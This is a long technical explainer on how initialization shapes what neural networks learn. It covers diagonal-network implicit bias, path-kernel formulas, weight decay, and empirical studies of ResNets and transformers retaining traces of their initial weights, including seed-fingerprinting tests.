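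When a network has several hidden units, each has its own factor a, so no single change of speed works for all of them. Azulay and colleagues obtain exact results for such networks only from special initializations. They also cite a 2020 proof by Vardi and Shamir that, for a single ReLU unit with the squared loss, no function of the weights can serve as Q. The linear invariant therefore has a clean counterpart in only some networks that learn features.

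### Depth and the sizes of the layers

In the diagonal network, each w_i used the same weight u_i twice, as if both layers always had equal weights. Azulay and colleagues let the layers differ and replace u_i² and v_i² with products of two separate weights. If the two layers start at sizes p and q, and the initial function is zero, the result is the same as in the original network with

α² = (p² + q²)/2

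The product pq doesn't determine the output at (4, −3). With p = q = 0.1, the output is again −4.07, but with p = 1 and q = 0.01, which give the same product of 0.01, it is only −0.52. In simulations with 100 examples and 1,000 inputs, of which five mattered, Azulay and colleagues found that a strong imbalance between the two factors kept the test error high even when their product was very small.

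With more layers, the network can get close to the sparse solution from larger initial weights. If we use w_i = u_i³ − v_i³ and choose α³ = 0.01, so that α ≈ 0.215, each cube starts at the same value as each square did with α = 0.1. The output at (4, −3) is then −6.3 instead of −4.07. Woodworth and colleagues prove that if all weights start equal, the solution at every depth approaches the one with the smallest sum of |w_i| as α goes to zero.

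Unequal starts can change even this limit. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*, show that networks with three or more layers minimize a weighted sum of absolute values, and that the weights in this sum depend on the relative sizes of the initial weights. The reason is the time a coordinate takes to grow from almost nothing. In a three-layer network whose weights for a coordinate start nearly equal and positive, this time is proportional to

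1/(initial size × input value)

If both coordinates start at the same size, the second grows first, because 4 is greater than 3, and the output at (4, −3) tends to −7.5. If the first starts 1.5 times larger, it grows first, because 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 is greater than 4, and training ends near (3.33, 0), with an output of 13.3. As the initial weights shrink to zero with their ratio fixed, the initial function vanishes, but the ratio still determines which solution the network reaches.

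In a two-layer diagonal network with equal layers, this ratio stops mattering in the limit. The coordinates grow exponentially, so one with a higher growth rate eventually overtakes one that started larger by any fixed factor.

### Pretraining followed by fine-tuning

Unequal starting weights arise when a network has already learned another task. Suppose pretraining leaves a diagonal network with a starting value of 1 for the first coordinate and 0.1 for the second, and we reset its output to zero by setting v_i = u_i. Fine-tuning on (3, 4) then gives the weights (3.26, 0.05) and an output of 12.9 at (4, −3). With 0.1 for both coordinates, the output was −4.07. Both networks start from the zero function and fit the same example, so their outputs differ only because of the feature sizes left by pretraining.

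*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* analyzes this case for two-layer diagonal networks. After pretraining, it keeps the first layer's features but resets the output to zero and the outgoing weights to a chosen size. Fine-tuning then minimizes a penalty of the same form as Q, with a separate α for each coordinate. Coordinates that pretraining used have a larger α, so the penalty for using them again is smaller.

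The penalty on a coordinate behaves locally like

|new weight|^m / |pretrained weight|^h

The exponent m ranges from 1, which favors using few coordinates, to 2, which doesn't. The exponent h ranges from 0, for no reuse of pretrained features, to 1, for the strongest reuse. The paper proves that m − h is always at least 1, so the strongest reuse rules out any preference for few coordinates, and vice versa. Intermediate values allow some of both, which helps when the new task needs only a few of the old task's features.

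The relative size of the layers before pretraining determines where a network falls on this scale. It doesn't affect the function learned in pretraining, which depends only on the sum p² + q². But only the first layer carries over to fine-tuning, so two pretrained networks that compute the same function can learn different functions when fine-tuned on the same data. Starting with a first layer smaller than the output layer allows fine-tuning to change the pretrained features more, and the paper reports that this also benefits image classifiers. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) also finds that relative layer size governs feature learning in two-layer linear networks with several outputs, and identifies a lazy regime that helps a network transfer what it has learned to new tasks. Its exact solutions require uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and a particular relation between the layers' initial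 weights.

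## An exact formula for networks whose kernel changes during training

We can't solve most networks by hand the way we solved the single-unit and diagonal networks, but an exact formula gives the trained output of any differentiable network, however much its features change. Like the fixed-kernel solution, the formula adds a sum over the training examples to the initial function. This resemblance started a debate about whether every trained network is a kernel model. It can also mislead readers into thinking that training always preserves the initial function.

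### The formula follows from the chain rule

Let ℓ′_i be the slope of the loss with respect to the prediction on example i. For half the squared error, it is f(x_i) − y_i. Under gradient flow, the weights of any differentiable network follow

dw/dt = −[ℓ′₁∇f(x₁; w) + … + ℓ′_n∇f(x_n; w)]

By the chain rule, the output at an input x changes at the rate ∇f(x; w)·dw/dt, which is

df(x)/dt = −[ℓ′₁K_t(x, x₁) + … + ℓ′_nK_t(x, x_n)]

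where K_t is the tangent kernel at time t. Adding up these changes over a run of length T gives

f_T(x) = f₀(x) − ∫₀ᵀ [ℓ′₁K_t(x, x₁) + … + ℓ′_nK_t(x, x_n)] dt

The derivation holds for any width, depth, initialization scale or architecture, as long as the network is differentiable. A ReLU network is not differentiable at the points where a unit switches on or off.

If the kernel stays fixed, we can take it out of the integral. Each training example then has a single coefficient, −∫ℓ′_i dt, the same for every x, and we recover the fixed-kernel solution. The same is true if only the kernel's overall size changes, so that K_t = c(t)K with c(t) > 0. The coefficients become −∫c(t)ℓ′_i dt, and a network trained to a perfect fit computes the same function as if its kernel had never changed. For the squared loss, the network can therefore depart from the fixed-kernel solution only if the kernel's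 shape changes.

### A correction that cancels the initial function

The earlier example of a single ReLU unit, f(x) = a·max(0, w·x), shows what a change of shape can do. There, a and the first entry of w both grew from 1 to 2 to fit a target of 4 at (1, 0), while the second entry of w stayed at 0.5. If s is the common value of the two growing weights, the kernel between (1, 0) and the test input (−0.25, 1) is

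−0.25s² + s(0.5 − 0.25s) = (s − s²)/2

At the start, s = 1 and the kernel is zero, so in a linearized network the output at (−0.25, 1) would stay at its initial value, 0.25. In the actual run, the kernel falls to −1 as s grows to 2, and the output, s(0.5 − 0.25s), falls to 0. The formula still contains f₀ = 0.25, but the correction of −0.25 cancels it.

The formula splits the total change into contributions from each training example and adds them to f₀. Any final value equals the initial value plus the total change, so the f₀ term is not evidence that the initial function persists.

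### The coefficients depend on the test input

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, rewrote the formula to look like a standard kernel model. He defined the path kernel as the tangent kernel added up over the run,

K_path(x, x_i) = ∫₀ᵀ K_t(x, x_i) dt

and multiplied and divided each term by it. The output becomes f₀(x) plus a sum of path-kernel terms. The coefficient of example i is the average of −ℓ′_i over the run, weighted by K_t(x, x_i). Since the weighting involves x, so does the coefficient.

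We can compute these coefficients for the ReLU unit. If we stop training when s reaches 1.9, the formula gives:

| Input | f₀ | Path kernel with (1, 0) | Coefficient | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2.04 | 1.28 | 3.61 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.32 | 1.40 | 0.95 |
| (−0.25, 1) | 0.25 | −0.19 | 1.07 | 0.05 |

In a fixed-kernel model, the single training example would have the same coefficient in all three rows. As training approaches a perfect fit, the path kernels here grow in size without limit, because they add up the tangent kernel over training and it settles at a nonzero value. The coefficients shrink toward zero, and their products with the path kernels stay finite.

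Among the functions that fit the data, the fixed-kernel solution is also the closest to f₀ in a norm we can compute before training. The path-kernel formula doesn't provide such a norm. Its kernel depends on the targets and on the path the weights take, so we have to train the network to find it. A few networks, such as the diagonal network, do minimize a known penalty, but this follows from their special structure. The formula also allows the correction to enter the initial null space. Each small update is a sum of current tangent-kernel terms, but updates made with different kernels can add up to a function that the initial kernel could not produce.

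### Are trained networks kernel machines?

Domingos concluded that deep networks are "mathematically approximately equivalent to kernel machines", models that store the training data and compare new inputs with them. He doubted that deep learning discovers new representations. He argued that gradient descent only selects from features, the gradients of the network's output, that the architecture defines in advance. He acknowledged that the coefficients depend on x but argued that they play much the same role as ordinary ones, giving more weight to examples on which the loss was more sensitive during training.

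The claim about representations doesn't follow from the formula. The architecture fixes the gradient as a function of the input and the weights, but the weights change during training. The features a network ends up using therefore depend on the targets. The formula applies whether the network's kernel never changes or changes completely.

Courtois and colleagues find it hard to interpret coefficients that depend on x. They prefer to leave the integral as it is, and observe that only the network's rate of change is exactly a kernel machine. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, similarly object that the coefficients of a standard kernel predictor depend only on the training data.

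Courtois and colleagues nevertheless side with Domingos on what networks can learn. They trained an image network to fill in shapes, using 10,000 outlines. Its output overlapped the correct answer by 99.8 percent on similar shapes, but by only 51 percent on a much more complicated one. A simple rule that scans each row and switches between outside and inside at every boundary point would solve every case. They take the failure as a sign that the network compares new shapes with known ones instead of applying this rule.

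Another of their experiments casts doubt on this explanation. For a one-dimensional version of the task, they designed a small network that can represent the rule exactly. Training found the rule at widths of 8 or more, but at smaller widths it did so only if the weights started very close to the hand-computed solution. A network trained on sequences with 10 boundary points also handled sequences with 20, to within an error of 10⁻⁷. The path-kernel formula describes gradient training whether or not a network finds the rule, so it can't explain why some networks fail.

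Domingos also argued that the formula explains why networks become unreliable far from their training data, as kernel methods often do. But this argument depends on the kernel, and the tangent kernel of a ReLU network doesn't shrink as inputs get farther apart, as a Gaussian kernel does. Domingos noted that inputs far apart can have similar gradients, as the peaks of a sine wave do.

### Exact formulas for finite steps

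The formula assumes infinitely small training steps, but real steps are finite. Courtois and colleagues replaced the integral with a sum over steps and showed that the error is on the order of the sum of the squared step sizes. For a fixed total training time, halving the step size roughly halves this error.

*An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) eliminates the error. During one step, the weights move in a straight line whose direction depends on the training gradients at the start of the step. The output at a test input changes by the inner product of this movement with the test gradient's average along the line. The paper's formula therefore keeps the training gradients fixed within each step and averages only the test gradient.

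The first training step of the product model f(x) = abx shows the difference. The model starts at a = 2 and b = 1, and its target at x = 1 is 10, so the error is 8. A step of size 1/16 raises the output from 2 to 5 and changes the tangent features from (1, 2) to (2, 2.5). The starting features give a kernel of 5 and a predicted rise of 8 × 5/16 = 2.5. The features averaged along the step are (1.5, 2.25). Their inner product with (1, 2) is 6, which gives the actual rise of 8 × 6/16 = 3.

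The result is a separate kernel machine for each training step, and Bell and colleagues call the collection an ensemble. Combining these machines into one requires two further conditions. The initial output f₀ must be the same for every input, which the researchers ensure by setting the last layer's weights to zero. The slopes ℓ′_i must also stay constant during training. This is true for cross-entropy if we treat the logarithms of the class probabilities as the network's outputs, because the loss on an example is then the negative of one of these outputs.

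With this choice, the training errors enter through the kernel instead of the coefficients, because the gradient of a log-probability shrinks as the network becomes confident in the correct class. The combined kernel still depends on the whole training run, including the labels.

Bell and colleagues checked the formula on a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on three classes of artificial data. Using 100 points per step to compute the average, they reproduced the network's outputs to machine precision. For a convolutional network trained on MNIST digits, 200 points per step gave a close match, but the single point used in the earlier approximation did not. *Novel Kernel Models and Exact Representor Theory for Neural Networks* (Shilton, Rana and colleagues, 2024) derives another exact description of finite steps, with higher-order terms that the tangent kernel leaves out.

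### Mini-batches, momentum and Adam

Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extend the formula to stochastic gradient descent, momentum, RMSprop and Adam. Their versions give the network's output averaged over the random choice of batches, with an error of order η, the step size, for the first three optimizers and √η for Adam. The proofs assume smooth networks, so they cover ReLU networks only between the points where units switch on or off.

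In all four versions, the expected output is f₀(x) plus a sum over training examples, but the kernel changes with the optimizer. With momentum, the error on an example at one step also affects later steps. Its influence fades by a factor of e every 1/(1 − β) steps, or every 10 steps if β = 0.9. With RMSprop and Adam, the divisors that rescale each weight's gradient also rescale that weight's contribution to the inner product between tangent features.

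This rescaling can make the kernel nonzero for a pair of inputs where the ordinary kernel is zero. The inputs (3, 4) and (4, −3) are orthogonal, but if we divide the first coordinate's contribution by 3 and the second's by 4, their inner product becomes 12/3 − 12/4 = 1. This is why sign descent changed the linear model's output at (4, −3) and gradient descent did not.

### A null-space theorem for the final kernel

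Guo and colleagues also prove a theorem about the error that remains after training. Let Δ(x) be the target function minus the trained output. If training minimizes the squared error over the whole distribution of inputs, the error falls at a rate proportional to the average of

Δ(x)K_T(x, x′)Δ(x′)

over independent inputs x and x′. This average can't be negative, and it must be zero when training comes to rest. The remaining error Δ then lies in the null space of the final kernel: averaging K_T(x, x′)Δ(x′) over x′ gives zero for every x. For stochastic gradient descent with small steps, Guo and colleagues show that Δ comes close to this null space with a probability that approaches 1 as the step size goes to zero.

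They conclude that training leaves the parts of the target outside the span of the tangent features untouched. This is correct in the lazy regime, where the null space doesn't change. When the kernel changes, the theorem describes only the null space at the end of training. A direction initially in the null space may have left it, as happened to the ReLU unit's output at (−0.25, 1), so we can't use the theorem to identify which parts of f₀ survived.

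It also assumes access to the whole data distribution. For a finite training set, the same argument gives K_T(X, X)r = 0, where r lists the errors on the training examples. If K_T(X, X) is invertible, this equation implies that the network fits its training data, but it doesn't constrain the network's outputs on other inputs.

Their experiments show that training can strongly reshape the kernel. At initialization, the normalized kernel between MNIST images showed no clear grouping by digit. After training, it was high for images of the same digit and close to zero for different digits. In another experiment, they trained a network only on the digits 0 to 4 and plotted the tangent features in two dimensions. The trained digits formed separate clusters, but the unseen digits 5 to 9 stayed mixed together, even those that look like a trained digit, such as 7, which looks like 1.

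Guo and colleagues interpret this as a failure to extrapolate. The plot is reasonable evidence that training organized the features around the training classes. But it compares the features of different images, not the network's outputs before and after training, so we can't tell from it how much of f₀ remained on the unseen digits.

A smaller experiment does isolate an effect of initialization that remains after training. It used six ReLU units, trained on inputs from 0 to 1.98 with the line 2x + 1 as the target. One unit switched on only above 2, so it was never active during training, its bias never changed, and its contribution above 2 came entirely from its initial weights. At test inputs above 2, it added tangent features that no training input had, and the test error was higher than in a network whose units all switched on within the training range.

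### Weight decay removes the initial function from the formula

Weight decay leads to a different formula, with no f₀ in it. Suppose that multiplying all the weights by a positive number c multiplies the output by c^L. Such a network is homogeneous of degree L. A ReLU network with L layers of weights and no biases is an example. Taking the derivative with respect to c at c = 1 gives

∇f(x; w)·w = Lf(x)

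Now add the penalty ½λ‖w‖² to the loss. At a stationary point, where the full gradient is zero,

λw = −[ℓ′₁∇f(x₁; w) + … + ℓ′_n∇f(x_n; w)]

Taking the inner product of both sides with ∇f(x; w) and dividing by λL gives

f(x) = −(1/λL)[ℓ′₁K_final(x, x₁) + … + ℓ′_nK_final(x, x_n)]

Here the coefficients don't depend on x, so the network is an ordinary kernel machine, though with a kernel that it learned. For half the squared error, we can solve for the training predictions and obtain

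f(x) = K_final(x, X)[K_final(X, X) + λL·I]⁻¹y

which is the standard formula for kernel regression with a penalty.

We can also follow f₀ as it disappears. Weight decay adds −λLf(x) to the rate of change of the output, so after a training time T

f_T(x) = e^(−λLT)f₀(x) − ∫₀ᵀ e^(−λL(T−t))[ℓ′₁K_t(x, x₁) + … + ℓ′_nK_t(x, x_n)] dt

In a network with three layers of weights, the coefficient of f₀ has fallen to about 5 percent by the time decay alone would have shrunk the weights to 37 percent of their initial size. The contributions of early updates shrink in the same way. Domingos handled a penalty differently, keeping the coefficient of f₀ at 1 and adding a separate term for the penalty's effect. Both versions are exact, so even the coefficient of f₀ depends on how we write the formula.

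In the single-unit network f(x) = a(w·x) with balanced layers, the output at (4, −3) ends at 6.13 without weight decay. With weight decay of λ = 0.1, the prediction at (3, 4) settles at 9.98, but the output at (4, −3) falls to about 0.04 by time 50 and tends to zero. The kernel between the two inputs starts at 12 and also tends to zero.

The result requires a homogeneous network trained until its weights stop changing. Biases in later layers break homogeneity. Normalization layers can make the output independent of the length of some weight vector. The loss gradient is then perpendicular to that vector and can't balance weight decay, which can prevent the network from having a stationary point.

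### Adaptive kernels in infinitely wide networks

Lauditi and colleagues turn the stationary-point formula into a method for predicting what infinitely wide networks learn. They study fully connected and convolutional networks with the output scaling that allows feature learning. A parameter γ₀ controls how far the features move, and the lazy regime is the limit γ₀ → 0. They solve equations for the distribution of hidden activations and gradients, which determine the final kernel, without training a network. The initial values are multiplied by e^(−λt) in these equations, so their direct contribution fades. The amount of computation grows with the cube of both the number of examples and the number of time steps, which limits the method to small datasets.

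The scaling matters because weight decay can also erase what a network has learned. Lauditi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, in the lazy regime, training a wide network for a very long time with weight decay shrinks its output to zero. With the feature-learning scaling, the updates from the data are large enough to balance the decay.

The theory was tested on a two-layer network with 5,000 hidden units, trained on 300 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. Kernel regression with the final kernel closely matched the network's outputs on test images when training used weight decay, but not when it didn't. A likely cause of the mismatch is that the kernel changed shape during training, so no single set of coefficients could describe the result. A large surviving f₀ is probably not the cause, because this scaling makes the initial function small in a wide network.

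Lauditi and colleagues cite earlier studies that found that the final kernel often predicts a network's outputs well even without weight decay. The path-kernel formula implies this if f₀ is small and the kernel takes its final shape before most of the learning happens, then changes only in size. Lauditi and colleagues note that no complete theory explains when this occurs.

On images of airplanes and automobiles, the adaptive kernels had lower test errors than the corresponding lazy kernels when there was enough data. For a narrow range of small training sets, the lazy kernels did better because the feature-learning networks overfitted.

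### What the starting weights can still decide

With f₀ gone, the starting weights can affect the trained function only through the stationary point that training reaches. That point also determines the final kernel. In any homogeneous network of degree 2 or more, setting all the weights to zero gives a stationary point, and some runs end there. For example, a single ReLU unit that starts at a = 1 and w = (−1, 0) is inactive on the training input (3, 4), so it gets no gradient from the data and weight decay shrinks it to zero. If w starts at (1, 0) instead, the trained unit fits the example almost exactly.

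Runs that fit the data can also end at different stationary points. Lauditi and colleagues find that infinitely many distributions of hidden activations satisfy the stationary-point equations even for a two-layer ReLU network with one training example. Those distributions may give the same predictions, but in other networks different stationary points give different predictions. In the three-layer diagonal network, weak weight decay leaves two stable solutions for the example (3, 4), each using a single coordinate. As in training without weight decay, the relative sizes of the starting weights determine which solution a run reaches, even if every run starts from the zero function.

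## Measurements of how much trained networks remember their initialization

With weight decay, the initial function drops out of the formula for a network that trains until its weights stop changing. Most real runs stop earlier, and some use no weight decay, so we need to measure how much of the initialization is left when they end. Several groups published such measurements for image classifiers and language models in 2025 and 2026.

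### Image classifiers that start with larger or smaller weights

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-9, a nine-layer image classifier, on 40,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. They multiplied the usual random initial weights by a scale σ between 0.1 and 2.5 and kept everything else the same. They trained 6,250 networks, one for each combination of 25 scales, five optimizers, five batch sizes and 10 seeds. Each network trained for 300 epochs (passes through the data) at a starting learning rate of 0.001. They define initialization memory as the gap in average test accuracy between the best scale and the worst.

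Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with batches of 128 images had the largest gap in test accuracy between scales. Test accuracy fell from 85.0 percent at the smallest scale to 58.6 percent at the largest, a gap of 26.5 points when calculated from unrounded accuracies, although average training accuracy was at least 99.5 percent at every scale. With batches of 16, the gap was 22.8 points. Momentum halved the gap at batch size 16 but hardly changed it at 128.

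At batch size 128, the gaps were only 4.3 points for Adam, 4.7 for AdamW and 4.0 for Muon. Weight decay can't explain Adam's smaller gap, because Adam ran without it. These figures come from the point in each run with the lowest validation loss, which Adam sometimes reached before it had fit the training data. The choice of point matters little, because at the end of training the validation accuracies at the two extreme scales still differ by 24 points for SGD and 2 points for Adam.

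Training for longer didn't close the gap, which was still 21.9 points with batches of 16 and about 26 points with batches of 128 after 5,000 epochs of SGD at a constant learning rate. Das and colleagues ran this test with a single seed, but in the shorter runs the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds at the same scale was less than 1 point.

### In these networks, scale acts like a learning rate

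These networks use batch normalization, which rescales each channel of a layer's output to a standard mean and spread. In the usual ResNet design it directly follows each convolution, so multiplying a convolution's weights by c doesn't change the network's output. But the gradient becomes c times smaller while the weights are c times larger, so each SGD step rotates the weight vector by an angle about c² times smaller. Increasing the scale from 0.1 to 2.5 therefore makes the angle about 625 times smaller.

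The experiment therefore has little effect on the shape of the initial function. It changes the size of the outputs, because the last layer has no normalization, and the effective learning rate, which is proportional to η/σ². The results at batch size 128 without regularization fit this interpretation well. A learning rate of 0.001 with σ = 0.1 gives 85.0 percent test accuracy, and a learning rate of 0.1 with σ = 1, which has the same η/σ², gives 84.8 percent. Across the 14 combinations that Das and colleagues tried with a ratio of 1 or less, accuracy falls from 88.1 to 58.6 percent as the ratio falls from 1 to 0.00016, with one reversal of about 3 points.

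Networks whose weights barely change direction may keep features close to their random initial ones, as in the lazy regime. The lowest accuracy, 58.6 percent, is between the two accuracies that Chizat and colleagues measured for their deliberately lazy CIFAR-10 classifiers. Das and colleagues did not track the tangent kernel, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

Adam is less sensitive to scale because its steps don't shrink with the gradient. A convolution with 3 by 3 patches and 256 input channels has 2,304 weights per output channel, and at σ = 2.5 a typical weight starts with a magnitude of about 2.5/√2304, or 0.05. At a learning rate of 0.001, Adam can move a weight that far in about 50 steps if the gradient keeps its sign, and the runs with batches of 128 have more than 90,000 steps.

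### Three clocks for forgetting

Das and colleagues argue that the number of epochs is the wrong unit of time for forgetting. They propose a different clock for each mechanism, where η_k is the learning rate at step k, b is the batch size and λ is the strength of L2 regularization, which acts as weight decay under SGD:

- noise from finite steps on mini-batches: (η₁² + η₂² + …)/b
- L2 regularization: λ(η₁ + η₂ + …)
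- adaptive optimizers such as Adam: η₁ + η₂ + …

The second clock is the easiest to check, because Das and colleagues varied both λ and the learning rate. The table gives results for SGD with batches of 128. The clock readings assume a constant learning rate, but the rate decayed during training, and accounting for this would roughly halve them. Most of the gaps come from a single seed.

| Learning rate | λ | L2 clock after 300 epochs | Gap in test accuracy (points) |
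|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 26.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 23.8 |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.47 | 21.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 18.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.94 | 17.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 9.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 9.4 | 0.9 |

Settings with the same clock reading have similar gaps, even when their learning rates differ by a factor of 10. Most of the gap disappears between readings of 1 and 5. At 5, weight decay alone would have shrunk the weights to less than 1 percent of their initial size. In a network with batch normalization, shrinking the weights also raises the effective learning rate, so decay brings runs that started at different scales to similar training conditions.

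The gap also tends to shrink as the noise clock increases. Without regularization, clock values of 0.0007, 0.07 and 7.3 at batch size 128 correspond to gaps of 26.5, 23.8 and 8.1 points. At batch size 16, a value of 4.7 corresponds to a gap of 9.7 points. In the 5,000-epoch run at batch size 128, the clock reached only 0.012 because it depends on the square of the learning rate, which was very small.

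Das and colleagues also measured how steeply validation accuracy changed with σ during training. When they plotted this slope against the clocks instead of epochs, the curves for the five batch sizes approximately coincided for both SGD and Adam. They present the clocks as a way to organize the experiments, not as a theorem about ResNets.

### The conservation law behind the clocks

The clocks come from the product model f(x) = abx, where the conserved quantity is D = a² − b². If training ends with the product ab = p, the final squared length of the weights is

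a² + b² = √(D² + 4p²)

Suppose the target is p = 10. Training from a = b = 1 ends at weights with a squared length of 20, while training from a = 10 and b = 0.1 ends at weights with a squared length of about 102. The final weights therefore depend on the initial ones, but both runs learn the same function, 10x. In the single-unit network with two inputs, the corresponding quantity did affect the function away from the training example.

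If g is the slope of the loss with respect to the product ab, one finite step of gradient descent multiplies D by exactly 1 − η²g². Mini-batch noise adds a variance proportional to 1/b (here b is the batch size) to the average of g², which produces the factor η²/b in the first clock. The second clock comes from weight decay, which shrinks D by the factor e^(−2λt).

The noise clock assumes the noise stays roughly constant, but in a network that fits every example, the individual gradients shrink toward zero, and so does the noise. This may be another reason 5,000 epochs changed so little.

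The third clock has less theoretical support. Das and colleagues prove that adaptive optimizers can change D by an amount proportional to η at each step, but changing D doesn't necessarily erase the initialization. For example, suppose sign descent trains the product model from a = 2 and b = 1, with a target of 10 at x = 1. Both weights rise by the same amount at every step and end near 3.7 and 2.7. D = a² − b² grows from 3 to 6.4, but a − b keeps its initial value of 1. Because sign descent conserves a − b instead of D, the strongest evidence that Adam forgets the scale is the experiment itself.

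### A standard recipe, and what the gap leaves out

Das and colleagues also tried a standard recipe for training ResNets, with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum of 0.9, weight decay of 0.0005 and randomly shifted and flipped images. They tested only two scales, σ = 0.1 and σ = 2.5, and at batch size 128 both gave 94.2 percent test accuracy after 200 epochs. If we count momentum as a tenfold increase in the learning rate, the L2 clock is about 31, so we would expect almost no gap based on the table above.

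They conclude that the regularizers that help a network generalize also erase its initialization. Their data support this for the scale of the weights but give little evidence about the initial function. The test averages accuracy over seeds, and two networks that are both right on 94.2 percent of images can still disagree on many of the rest. The test images also come from the same collection as the training images, and on such images even a kernel model can lose most of its initial function.

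In deeper networks, the gap reflects both memory of the initialization and a failure to train. With SGD at batch size 128, the gap was 24.2 points for a 56-layer ResNet and 20.4 for a 110-layer one, but these networks no longer fit the training data at large scales. Shifting and flipping the images reduced the gap for ResNet-9 from 26.5 to 18.9 points at the low learning rate. The networks trained on these altered images at the largest scale also fell well short of a perfect fit.

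### Untrained transformers favor particular tokens

Testing whether the initial function produced by a particular seed survives training requires comparing the trained network with its own untrained version. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for language models in *Transformers Are Born Biased*. They first fed untrained transformers sequences of random tokens and recorded the next token to which each model gave the highest probability.

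With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, an unbiased model would choose each token about 0.002 percent of the time. An untrained GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion weights chose the same token after 10.2 percent of sequences of 1,024 tokens. With a second seed, its most common choice was a different token, at 6.35 percent. Both seeds used the same embedding table, so the bias came from the layers above it. The effect was much weaker in a small model with the LLaMA-2 architecture, which chose no token more than 0.09 percent of the time.

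Li and colleagues trace the preference to activation functions that treat positive and negative inputs differently. ReLU outputs are never negative, so even two unrelated inputs produce activation vectors that point partly in the same direction. In a wide random network, the expected cosine between these vectors is 1/π, or about 0.32, after one layer. It rises to 0.49 after two and approaches 1 with more depth. With tanh, which is symmetric around zero, the expected cosine stays at zero.

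Attention amplifies this effect. In an untrained model, each token attends almost equally to all earlier ones, so the output is close to an average over the sequence. Averaging T activation vectors preserves their common part and shrinks the parts that differ. After one ReLU layer, the expected cosine between the averages of two sequences is

T/(T + π − 1)

or 0.98 for 128 tokens. Real transformers also pass each layer's input along unchanged, which weakens the effect. In a full 12-layer model, the average cosine between the final vectors of different sequences was 0.46, compared with 0.25 without attention and almost zero with attention alone.

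The shared direction depends on the random weights, and tokens whose output weights point in that direction get high scores. Li and colleagues found that in 76 of 100 untrained models, the token closest to this direction was also the one the model predicted most often.

### A faint trace after 10 billion tokens of training

Li and colleagues then trained 12-layer models on about 10 billion tokens of web text and compared each model's last hidden layer with that of its untrained version. They chose this layer over the predicted tokens because training acts most directly on the predictions. They took the 50 hidden units with the highest average activation in the untrained model and correlated their activations on the same random sequences before and after training. The correlations were small and overlapped with those for models from a different seed, but were higher on average.

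Their fingerprinting method, SeedPrint, turns this difference into a statistical test. It feeds both models sequences of random vectors in place of token embeddings, so the input is even less like text. It then selects the hidden units that are unusually active in both models. For each unit, it computes Kendall's τ, which is the share of sequence pairs that the unit's activation puts in the same order in both models minus the share it puts in opposite orders. It then tests whether these values are higher than those from unrelated random data.

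The test linked each of four LLaMA-style models, trained from different seeds, to its own initialization, with p-values between 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 6 × 10⁻⁴. Comparing a model with another seed's initialization gave p-values of 0.035 or higher, even though all four models had trained on the same text in the same order. Models with the Qwen architecture gave similar results. Some information about the initial weights therefore remains detectable after this amount of training.

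A very small p-value can come from a small effect. With 10,000 sequences, Kendall's τ for two unrelated models has a standard deviation of about 0.0067. If 50 hidden units gave independent values, an average τ of 0.006 would produce a p-value near 10⁻⁹. The two models would then rank 50.3 percent of pairs of sequences in the same order, compared with 50 percent by chance.

Correlation also doesn't measure how far apart two models' predictions are. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) points out that two simple models can have almost perfectly correlated scores even when one is far more confident than the other. The paper instead uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the models' actual next-token probabilities. Li and colleagues report no such measure for normal text, so we can't tell from their test whether the trace affects anything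 a user would notice.

Other SeedPrint tests used models with 7 billion weights, including one that had trained on 500 billion further tokens. These tests compared fine-tuned models with the pretrained LLaMA-2, not with its random initial weights. They therefore show that traces of pretraining survive fine-tuning, which is less surprising than traces of the initialization surviving pretraining.

Li and colleagues also link the initial state to attention sinks, the tendency of trained transformers to attend heavily to the first token. Averaging i random vectors divides their variance by i, so at the start of training the first position has a much larger variance than later ones. When they rescaled the attention outputs to even out the variance across positions, the sinks almost disappeared and the model predicted text about as well as before. But the rescaling applied throughout training,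 so the experiment can't separate the effect of the initial state from that of the changed architecture.

### On ordinary text, seeds become harder to tell apart

In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) compared models on web text instead of random input. They trained models with 1 billion weights on 100 billion tokens and had each one continue a million web pages from their first 50 characters. They trained a classifier to identify which of three models had written a text. Guessing would be right 33.3 percent of the time.

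The classifier was right 39.9 percent of the time when the models differed only in their initial weights, and 46.1 percent when they also differed in the order of the training data. Much of the difference between the models lay in word frequencies, since a classifier given only token counts reached 38.0 and 44.5 percent. The models that differed in both ways had similar scores on standard tests, such as 52.2, 51.4 and 52.0 percent on HellaSwag.

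Suzuki and colleagues then extended training to 1 trillion tokens and repeated the comparison at six points, starting at 10 billion. The classifier's accuracy fell during training, both for models with different initial weights and for models with different data orders. The models' outputs became more alike as they learned from the same data.

Two trained models can also resemble each other because they share training data rather than weights. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) gave 32 language models 250 short prompts, mostly about facts, and compared each model's 20 highest-ranked tokens in a late layer. Their score is the number of tokens on both models' lists divided by the number on at least one. Pythia models of different sizes, which share training data but no weights, scored 0.48 on average. Three models fine-tuned from a known base scored 0.39 with that base, and models with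 no known relationship scored 0.22.

After a correction for tokens that are common in any context, the first two scores were nearly equal, at 0.35 and 0.33. So on prompts like these, shared data can make models about as similar as inherited weights do. But the comparison is uneven, because each of these two groups contains only three pairs and the fine-tuned models had a lot of further training.

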